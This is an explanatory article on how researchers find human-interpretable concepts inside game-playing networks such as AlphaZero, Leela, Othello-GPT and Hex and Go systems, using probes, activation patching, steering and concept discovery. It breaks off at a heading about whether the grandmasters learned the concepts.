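# Human-interpretable concepts inside specialist game and science AI systems

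## What is a specialist system, and how can a concept be found inside one?

A specialist system is an AI system trained for one narrow domain, such as a single board game or the prediction of protein structures. The best-known examples are chess programs, the strongest of which beat any human player but can do nothing else. Most recent specialist systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights or parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Nobody programs the definition of a passed pawn, or the reason an exposed king is dangerous, into a chess network of this kind. Since about 2021, researchers have examined specialist networks to see whether such *concepts* form in them anyway. A concept here is a property of the input that people in the field have a name for and can compute or label.

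### Two chess networks and an Othello network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself (self-play), starting from random moves with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, the conventional program that had won the 2016 computer championship. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. The same procedure produced strong players of Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on learning programs for games, treats this as the first proof that a program can be both general and strong. However, only the training method is general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

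Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source project on the same plan. Volunteers' computers generate its self-play games, so the project doesn't need a large computing centre, and anyone can download the finished networks (*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, 2023). Leela's current networks are transformers. A transformer splits its input into units called *tokens* and keeps a separate list of numbers for each one. At every layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens, computing how much each token takes from each of the others. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and one of the board's 64 squares in Leela. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a transformer instead of Leela's older type of network gains more than 100 points of Elo, a rating based on game results. Weak human players are rated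 around 500 and the strongest near 3000, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that has never received a board as input. In Othello, two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a row of discs trapped between two of the opponent's discs changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the middle four, which are filled from the start. The network's only task is to continue a list with a legal move. Unlike AlphaZero, it was not given the rules or trained to win, a contrast that *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) also draws.

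### From position to move

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are the network's *activations*. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a network with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

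The computation in a chess network splits into two parts at the end. The *policy head*, called a *policy network* when it is a separate network, assigns a probability to each possible move. The *value head* predicts the result of the game from the current position. In AlphaZero, this prediction ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

In a real game, the system chooses moves through a *tree search* rather than directly from either output. The search is a program outside the network that tries out sequences of moves and has the network evaluate the resulting positions. It favours moves that have a high probability and a high value and that it has not yet visited often. Training then shifts the policy towards the moves the search preferred and the value towards the actual result of the game, which improves the network for the next round of search. With the network guiding its search, AlphaZero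 could examine far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second compared with 70 million.

The studies of concepts leave out the tree search because programmers wrote it and its workings are already known. McGrath and colleagues wanted to study the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play, and Jenner and colleagues wanted to know which algorithms arise within the network itself. Such a network can still play well without search. The Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess with only one evaluation per position.

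### Reading concepts off the activations

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*. A researcher collects many positions, computes the concept for each by some independent means, records the activations of one layer, and fits a weighted sum of those activations to the concept by regression:

predicted concept = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, and the regression chooses the w's and b without changing the network. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, which has hand-written functions that score features such as king safety and mobility. They programmed 116 more themselves, for features such as forks, pins and pawn structures.

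This invented example of the arithmetic uses four positions, a layer with only two activations, and a score for how much danger the king is in.

| Position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | King danger | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Regression gives the weights 4 and 2, with b = 0. The probe misses by 1 in every position, so its squared errors add up to 4. Somebody who ignored the activations and always guessed the average danger, 3, would have squared errors of 4, 0, 4 and 16, which is 24 in all. The usual score for a probe, r², compares the two totals:

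r² = 1 − 4/24 ≈ 0.83

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. The toy score is misleadingly high, because three adjustable numbers will almost always fit four positions fairly well. This problem is much worse with 16,384 activations, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and they computed r² on positions they had not used for fitting.

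A high r² means little without a baseline. A complete chess position already contains every fact about king safety, so a network's layers can only put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. The AlphaZero study therefore also fitted probes to the raw input. The difference between a layer's score and the raw-input score measures what the network's computation contributes. The study also replaced the concept with random numbers, which a sound probe should fail to predict.

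Li and colleagues used another control, a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. This control is useful because a probe can beat simple guessing even on an untrained network. Guessing "empty" for every square of the Othello board is wrong 47% of the time, while a linear probe on the random network was wrong only 27 to 29% of the time.

Probes can find only the concepts that somebody thought to label. To search without labels, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to reproduce part of the first network's computation. The second network builds its output from a large set of directions (fixed patterns across the activations), called *sparse features* because only a few can be active at once. Researchers then look at the positions in which a direction is most active and try to name it.

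Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for a Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, and checked some of the names against explicit rules. One feature is active on squares that hold an enemy knight, and it matches its rule perfectly. Another seems to mark squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one. That description fits 67% of the feature's activations, but the feature is active in only 10% of the cases that fit the description. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the transcoder's features an average of 4.15, compared with 2.05 for single neurons. The features are therefore much easier to interpret than raw neurons, but the chess term a researcher gives one may describe it only loosely.

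### Interfering with the computation

To find out whether the output depends on a concept, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. The crudest method is *ablation*, which means disabling some activations, for instance by setting them to zero, and seeing how much worse the output gets. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that networks tend to spread one concept over many activations and to use one activation for several concepts. Disabling a few activations therefore disrupts much besides the concept being tested.

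*Activation patching* disturbs the network less, because the replacement values come from a real computation. In the Leela study, Jenner and colleagues took a chess puzzle and made a second version with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both, then ran it on the original again while substituting the activations from the altered version at one square and one layer. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, that square at that layer held information the network needed. They measured the fall in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. Millière and Buckner describe the reverse procedure, which copies activations from the original run into the altered one to see whether they restore the original answer. The choice of alteration matters in both directions. If the two inputs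 differ in many respects, the patch carries all of those differences at once, and the result provides little evidence about any one concept.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations. Lin and colleagues replace the activations h with h + αf, where f is one feature's current contribution and α is a number they choose; setting α to −1 removes the contribution. They then record how the probability of a given move changes. Li and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Othello-GPT. They adjusted the activations until a probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. This test is more demanding because almost any damage can make a network worse, while producing the right moves for a different board takes a much more specific change.

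### Decodable, used, reusable

These tools support claims of different strength. A concept is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations, which is the weakest evidence. Suppose the next layer in the invented example multiplies both activations by zero. The probe still scores 0.83, but king danger has no influence on any move. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The probing evidence for human chess concepts in AlphaZero is of this kind, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it measures correlation, not causation.

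A concept is *used* if changing it changes the output. This is a stronger standard than finding information about the concept in the activations, because that information may have no effect on the output. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories set three conditions for an activation pattern to represent something: it must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. A probe alone can test only the first condition, while an intervention can test the second. Interventions can also mislead, since activations far outside their normal range may disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers studying look-ahead in Leela and the board in Othello-GPT aim to show that these concepts are used, not just present.

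A concept is *reusable* if it helps the network with a new task. A chess network might use king danger only in one fixed calculation that chooses a move, and then the concept would not help with anything else. Researchers can test for reuse by measuring *transfer*. They train the network further on a new task and check whether it learns better or faster than a network that starts from random weights. A gain shows that something carried over from the earlier training, but not what it was. To find out whether a particular concept helped, a researcher would have to interfere with that concept while the network performs the new task.

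### Two senses of "modular"

People easily confuse two meanings of "modular". A skill may sit in its own part of a network, so that an engineer could remove it and leave the rest intact, or it may be able to exist without general competence. AlphaZero shows that chess skill is modular in the second sense, since its chess network has no other competence. This doesn't show that skills occupy separate parts of that network, where king safety and mobility may well share the same activations. Conversely, a general language model's chess skill might sit in one removable part even though it developed through very broad training.

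Both claims bear on proposals to build strong narrow tools instead of general AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to block systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but to allow "Tool AI" without that combination. His example of a capable but narrow tool is AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and he notes that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the language model GPT-4. If skills separate easily, tools like these can become very strong without becoming general. Neither author thinks the separation is clean. Drexler argues that translation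 is a bounded task but requires knowledge of sport, technical subjects and human motives. He expects areas of training to overlap, and wants to bound the task rather than the system's knowledge. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that driving a car safely and reliably requires extensive knowledge of the world, even though it is nominally a narrow task.

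## Does AlphaZero learn the concepts that human players use?

Researchers had found human concepts in neural networks before anyone looked inside AlphaZero. But those networks had learned from photographs that people labelled or text that people wrote, so the concepts could have come from the data. AlphaZero's chess network saw no human games and was not rewarded for resembling a human player. If human concepts appear there too, they most likely come from the game itself. McGrath and colleagues tested this in a study released in 2021 and published in revised form in the journal PNAS in 2022. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

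### How the probes worked

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that turns a chess position into a number. The simplest functions return 1 or 0, for example 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others return a score.

The functions from Stockfish 8 score material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and more, and a *total score* combines them. The king safety score, for example, depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its pawns shelter it. Separate values for each side and each phase of the game bring the total to 93 concepts. Stockfish 8 is an old version, but the newest versions have no readable parts of this kind, because Stockfish switched to a neural network and its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2023, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025)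 notes. The 116 functions that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves are narrower. One is true if a knight attacks two pieces more valuable than itself and is not pinned.

The positions came from 100,000 human games drawn at random from the ChessBase archive. After duplicate positions were removed, 100,000 were sampled to fit each probe of a graded concept and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, the positive and negative examples were balanced, which left about 50,000 positions for the rarest concepts. Because the positions stayed the same throughout, any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from the network.

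For a graded concept, the fitting procedure looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

Here z is the 16,384 activations of one block in one position, c is the concept's value in that position, and N is the number of positions. The first term is the mean squared error. The second adds a penalty proportional to the size of each weight, so a weight stays above zero only if it reduces the error by more than its penalty. With λ at 0.01, a weight of 0.5 has to reduce the mean squared error by more than 0.005. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe uses a function to map its weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Its score is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

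The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at every block and at many points in a training run of one million steps, where each step adjusts the network's weights once using 4,096 positions. For each concept, they plotted the probes' scores as a surface over training time and depth. They called this a *what-when-where plot* because it shows what the network learns, when in training it learns it, and in which blocks. The edges of each plot are baselines, with the raw input at depth zero and the untrained network at step zero. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

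### What appears, when and where

For most concepts, scores are low in the first blocks and throughout the first part of training. At around 32,000 steps, many of them rise together. From then on, a typical score climbs quickly over the early blocks and levels off at about block 10. The later blocks must therefore be choosing moves or computing something that none of the concepts describes. A second training run from different random weights produced very similar plots.

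Probes for Stockfish's total score had a very low r² until about 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeded 0.75 after block 10. McGrath and colleagues call this accuracy surprising, but Stockfish's total score and AlphaZero's value head both estimate who is winning, and any two good estimates of the same thing will largely agree. Narrower concepts provide better evidence that AlphaZero learns human concepts in particular, because a network could judge positions well without a readable signal for "the opponent can capture my queen". Probes for queen captures and for threats of mate were highly accurate.

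In the trained network, the accuracy of the probes for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores (imbalance compares the two sides' mix of pieces) peaks in an early block and then falls steeply. The later blocks may use this information and discard it, or they may store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. AlphaZero may also have learned to value material differently from Stockfish. Earlier analysts of its games had concluded that it values unequal exchanges of pieces differently, and the material probe loses accuracy in the later blocks only after about 100,000 training steps, when the network is already strong.

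In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a very different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used positions that experts had labelled with six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Their best probes were about 80 to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50 to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18 (chance is 50%). They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. The drop in accuracy doesn't establish this, because it would also occur if the later layers had already used a concept and were computing the move.

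Probes never find some other concepts, but a failed probe is poor evidence that a concept is absent. For example, probes did badly at counting a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop, which chess teachers treat as a sign of a bad bishop. Most of the failures involve pawns, and the penalty on the probe's weights may be to blame, since pawns are more numerous than other pieces and a probe needs many weights to track them. The penalty also seems to affect a simple count of material. A probe can read either side's count from the raw input, but it can't read the difference between the two, even though that is also a weighted sum of the input. It finds the difference only in the trained network, and most accurately in the later blocks. The penalty apparently leaves the probe too few weights to cover both sides' pieces in the raw input.

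### A threat of mate and twelve lost queens

One of the custom concepts is true when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player to move had to pass. In one example, White is to move and has a king on g1 behind unmoved pawns on f2, g2 and h2. No white piece can defend the first rank, and Black has a rook on e8 with a clear path to e1. If White passed, the rook would move to e1 and give mate, because it would attack along the rank and White's own pawns would block the king's escape. The concept is true here even though neither king is in check and no piece is under attack.

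To detect this checkmate properly, a network has to follow the rook down the file, register the check from e1 and establish that the king has no escape. The probe's accuracy on this concept keeps rising throughout the network, which is consistent with a computation that takes several stages. McGrath and colleagues found related evidence when they split each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in the first block marks diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appear in later blocks, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. A pattern in block 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square.

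The 2021 version concludes from the mate-threat result that the network looks at least one move ahead. The 2022 version says only that it "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. That caution is justified, because a heuristic that recognises a bare back rank and an open file would also let the probe detect mate threats in many positions without any look-ahead. Later experiments on Leela tested for look-ahead by altering the network's activations.

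The second sign of look-ahead comes from the mistakes of the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the fully trained network. Among the worst 0.05% of its errors were twelve positions where it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen.

Suppose the players are exchanging queens, and Black has just captured White's. White is now a queen down, so Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position as badly losing for White. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search continues until an exchange is over before relying on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network does better if it allows for the recapture. The probe, which reads that network's activations, then predicts a roughly level position. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the pattern is striking, and "Acquisition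 of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports that it came from the first combination of concept, block and training step tried.

### From concepts to the value head

So far the probes have predicted concepts from activations. To connect concepts with the network's output, the authors reversed the direction and predicted the value head from concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w·c + b)

The c's are now concept scores, and tanh keeps the result within the value head's range. Fitting this formula at successive points in training shows how closely the network's value estimate follows each concept.

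The first version of the formula contains only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights settle close to the values in beginners' books, where a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The second version uses six of Stockfish's scores. Material and space are the first to get weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps and become important only from about 32,000, when the probes for many concepts also start to succeed. Imbalance never gets much weight, which fits its disappearance from the later blocks. The order is less certain for the minor concepts. Space came late in the 2021 version of the paper but is among the first in the 2022 version, which averages over three training runs.

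Kramnik came to a similar conclusion from the games alone, before he saw any of the other results. He studied 100 games from each of three pairings between successive stages of AlphaZero's training. The network at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions and lost all 100 games to the network at 32,000. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. By 128,000 steps the network could predict which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted sacrificed material and then defended well enough to keep it.

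The agreement between Kramnik and the regression makes the sequence more credible, but it doesn't prove that the value head computes anything like Stockfish's material score. Extra material wins games, so any accurate predictor of results would give material a large weight, whatever it computed internally.

### Openings and human history

AlphaZero's range of first moves narrowed during training, while that of human players widened over time. Entropy measures this spread. It is zero if White always plays the same move and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all 20 legal first moves are equally likely. The untrained network starts at 4.32 bits and falls to an average of 2.86 after a million steps, roughly the spread of seven equally likely moves. Recorded human games from before 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares (1. e4). Top-level human play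 had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is rough because the archive has just 135 games from before 1800 and mostly records fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its early, weak play. AlphaZero's training games also contain deliberate randomness, which keeps unusual moves in the record.

AlphaZero also learned standard openings abruptly. Black has 20 possible replies to 1. e4, and at the start of training AlphaZero gave the four classical ones (c5, c6, e5 and e6) a combined probability of 20%, the same as random choice. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, this rose to 80%. Material and mobility were becoming important to the value head at about the same time, and the authors suggest that the network needed those concepts before it could recognise a good opening.

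AlphaZero's training runs don't all settle on the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, many experts now consider two of Black's third moves equally good: a6, the traditional choice, and Nf6, the Berlin defence. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to a6. Yet the concept plots, which are available for only two of the runs, barely differed. The rules of chess seem to determine the concepts more firmly than they determine the choice between equally good openings.

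### What the probes leave open

Probes measure only correlation, so a probe for king danger might be detecting another property that usually occurs with it. Testing on new positions doesn't help, because the two properties will occur together there too. The usual remedy is to change one property and hold the rest fixed, but this is rarely possible in chess positions. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so one concept cannot change without the other. Changing the network's activations instead of the position avoids this difficulty, though abnormal activations can also produce misleading results.

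The penalty on weights also distorts the scores. If some activations marked the square of any queen the opponent can capture, the network would have complete information about queen captures. But a sparse probe would keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, so r² would fall short of 1. There is also no r² threshold at which a concept counts as present.

The list of concepts is arbitrary too. Stockfish's threats score combines the existence of a threat with an estimate of its seriousness, so a low r² could mean that the network doesn't compute the threat or that it assesses it differently. Any list drawn up in advance will also miss concepts that nobody thought to include, and most of the unlabelled patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, another team searched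 for such unnamed concepts and taught some of them to grandmasters.

Two later projects tested the probing method. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the original study. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* therefore reports the same kind of probing on older Leela networks with the 20-block design. The plots for eight concepts closely resemble AlphaZero's, with check appearing first in training and threats to the queens soon after, so the finding doesn't depend on one private network. However, Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe detects a concept and how important the concept is to the network.

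### Hex: probes against behaviour

One way to test whether a system can act on a concept is to put it in a position where it loses if it doesn't. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, using an AlphaZero-style system that another researcher had trained on a 9×9 board. Hex players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the first to build a chain between their own two edges of the board wins. The best-known concept is the *bridge*, two pieces of one colour separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

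The study covers nine such patterns and uses 2,500 generated boards for each, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, it also uses a scrambled version of every board, with the cells always rearranged in the same way. The scrambled boards carry the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. The gap between a probe's accuracy on unscrambled and scrambled boards measures what the network has learned about the game. This gap was large for most patterns, especially when they were already connected to the edges and could decide the game at once.

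The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. In a bridge test, the opponent intrudes into the bridge, and the system loses unless it fills the other cell. By the end of training, the system passed the tests for all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with *dead cells*, empty cells that cannot affect the result whichever player fills them, and still played pointless moves in about 25% of those tests. The probes for dead cells were also weaker. The pointless moves may not reflect a gap in the system's understanding of Hex, because its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won position carries no penalty.

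During training, the full system with tree search started passing the tests before the policy network alone did, and behaviour generally improved before probe results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers a concept and the network then learns it as training pushes the policy towards the search's choices. A search can find the one saving move by trying out the alternatives, without any concept of a bridge, so the tests are better evidence of a concept when the policy network passes them alone.

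Probes detected patterns that could win immediately best in the final layers, and patterns useful only in the long run best in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see the same tendency in the chess plots, where detection of check peaks in higher blocks than detection of imbalance. One explanation they offer is that immediately winning patterns feed more directly into the choice of move.

Agreement between probes and behaviour is stronger evidence than either alone, but it does not show that the network *uses* the information a probe detects. Showing that would require evidence that the network misplays a bridge when it represents the bridge incorrectly, and the authors did not test this. All their tests for helpful patterns can also be described more simply as tests of whether the network stops an opponent who is about to win.

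### Go: concepts from human commentary

Many Go concepts are harder to program than chess and Hex concepts. For example, nobody has exact rules for *sente*, roughly the initiative, or for good and bad *shape*. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead took their labels from human comments. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated move by move for weaker players, with some 458,000 comments on full-size boards. They then used probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given word. They tested 30 Go terms and, as a control, 60 ordinary words.

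Researchers probed two networks. One learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and plays like a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, is an open-source system similar to AlphaZero and trained by reinforcement learning. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen position whose comment contains a given word above one whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
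|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Commentators rarely mention what both players can see, so comments are noisy labels, which lowers all the scores. Some words can be predicted well with little understanding of Go. A nearly empty board is enough to predict comments about the opening, and the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89. The vaguer ideas, which were the reason for using commentary, scored only modestly above chance.

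The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97 across words. This may only reflect which words are easy to predict from any sensible encoding of the board, so it does not establish that imitation and reinforcement learning lead to the same concepts.

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for four patterns: walls, cuts, eyes and ladders. Probes detected these best in the early layers, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, whereas the commentary terms were clearest in the middle and later layers. Ladders were by far the hardest to detect. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, and the chase can run across the whole board, so judging it means following a long sequence of moves. Go programs have often struggled with ladders. The imitation network often misplayed them, and they were harder to detect in its activations than in ELF OpenGo's.

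## Does AlphaZero know things about chess that people can learn from it?

Every probe described so far relies on a label from Stockfish's code, a researcher's own function or a commentator's remark, so it cannot find an idea that no human player has had. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, which gave people a reason to think such ideas exist. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version in PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for such ideas and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

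Schut and colleagues define superhuman knowledge as either knowledge that people lack or new ways of reasoning with knowledge they have. They set aside cases where a program beats people simply by calculating more.

### A concept as a direction

The study defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Inside the network, a concept is a direction v, with one number for each activation in a layer. For a position with activations z, multiplying each activation by its number in v and adding the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe computes its score the same way, but it learns v from labels, which are not available here.

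AlphaZero's tree search supplies the missing information. From a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many worse lines that it also explored. If the preferred line pursues an idea, the score for that idea should be higher along it than along a worse line. The authors therefore look for v by solving this problem:

minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

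Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and worse lines, and T is the length of the line. Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which removes irrelevant activations. An all-zero v would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version needs an extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.

Suppose the minimum gap is 1 and the layer has only two activations. After one move, they are (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (4, 1) and (1, 2). The smallest v that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0), which produces gaps of 1 and 1.5 and gives the second activation zero weight.

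The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the smallest solution. However, in a layer with 16,384 activations, many directions separate two lines by accident. The researchers reduce this risk by adding worse lines that branch off after one or more moves of the preferred line. They also discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

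To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions from its games where the network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. They chose which layers to study by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. For each set of games, they computed the *rank* of the activations, the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, in the policy head, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board inputs had almost equal ranks, 728 and 730, so a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference.

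Schut and colleagues take the higher ranks as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. This inference is weak because AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its activations may distinguish positions from those games more finely without containing any idea new to a grandmaster.

### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

Many of the directions found this way may fit only one position or repeat a familiar concept. The researchers therefore kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples. These examples, called *prototypes*, are other positions in which v scores higher along AlphaZero's preferred line than along a worse one. The student network is a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that can already play chess but chooses the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. The researchers trained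 the student to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished network's on some prototypes, then measured how often the two networks chose the same move on prototypes left out of the student's training.

A strong teacher might improve a weak student with any positions, so other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. They improved much less. Fifty rounds of training on a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Filtering out concepts that students couldn't learn this way removed 97.6% of them.

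Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good chess lessons in general, whether or not they convey one particular concept. The students, and later the grandmasters, learned from positions selected using the direction v, but never received v itself.

A second filter tested for novelty. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, extracts from each set of games an ordered list of the main directions in its activations. The authors then approximated v as closely as possible with the first k directions from each list:

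novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

The errors are squared distances. A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games express the concept better, and a concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could also pass, because the score only compares what occurs in games.

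### The trial with four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles, took part. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In Phase 1, they chose a move in four positions per concept. In Phase 2, they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations. In Phase 3, they chose moves in new positions from the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. Counting the repeats in Phase 2, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

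A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the PNAS version, reports the scores without saying which player achieved which:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

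### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one Phase 1 puzzle, White has to decide where to develop a bishop. The grandmaster moves it to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5. Black can chase it away by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This leads to the position the grandmaster was aiming for, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

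The difference matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's knight then moves to g4, opening a line from Black's bishop to the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White has no immediate checkmate and continues to develop. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

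Another puzzle for the same concept looks very different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's king. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance was "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in Phase 1 and two in Phase 3.

The paper says it is not clear what the two positions have in common, but suggests that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term or preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. It also reports links between the concept's direction and the directions for White's space and for recapturing material, though those labels would fit a great many chess positions.

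### Did the players learn the concepts?

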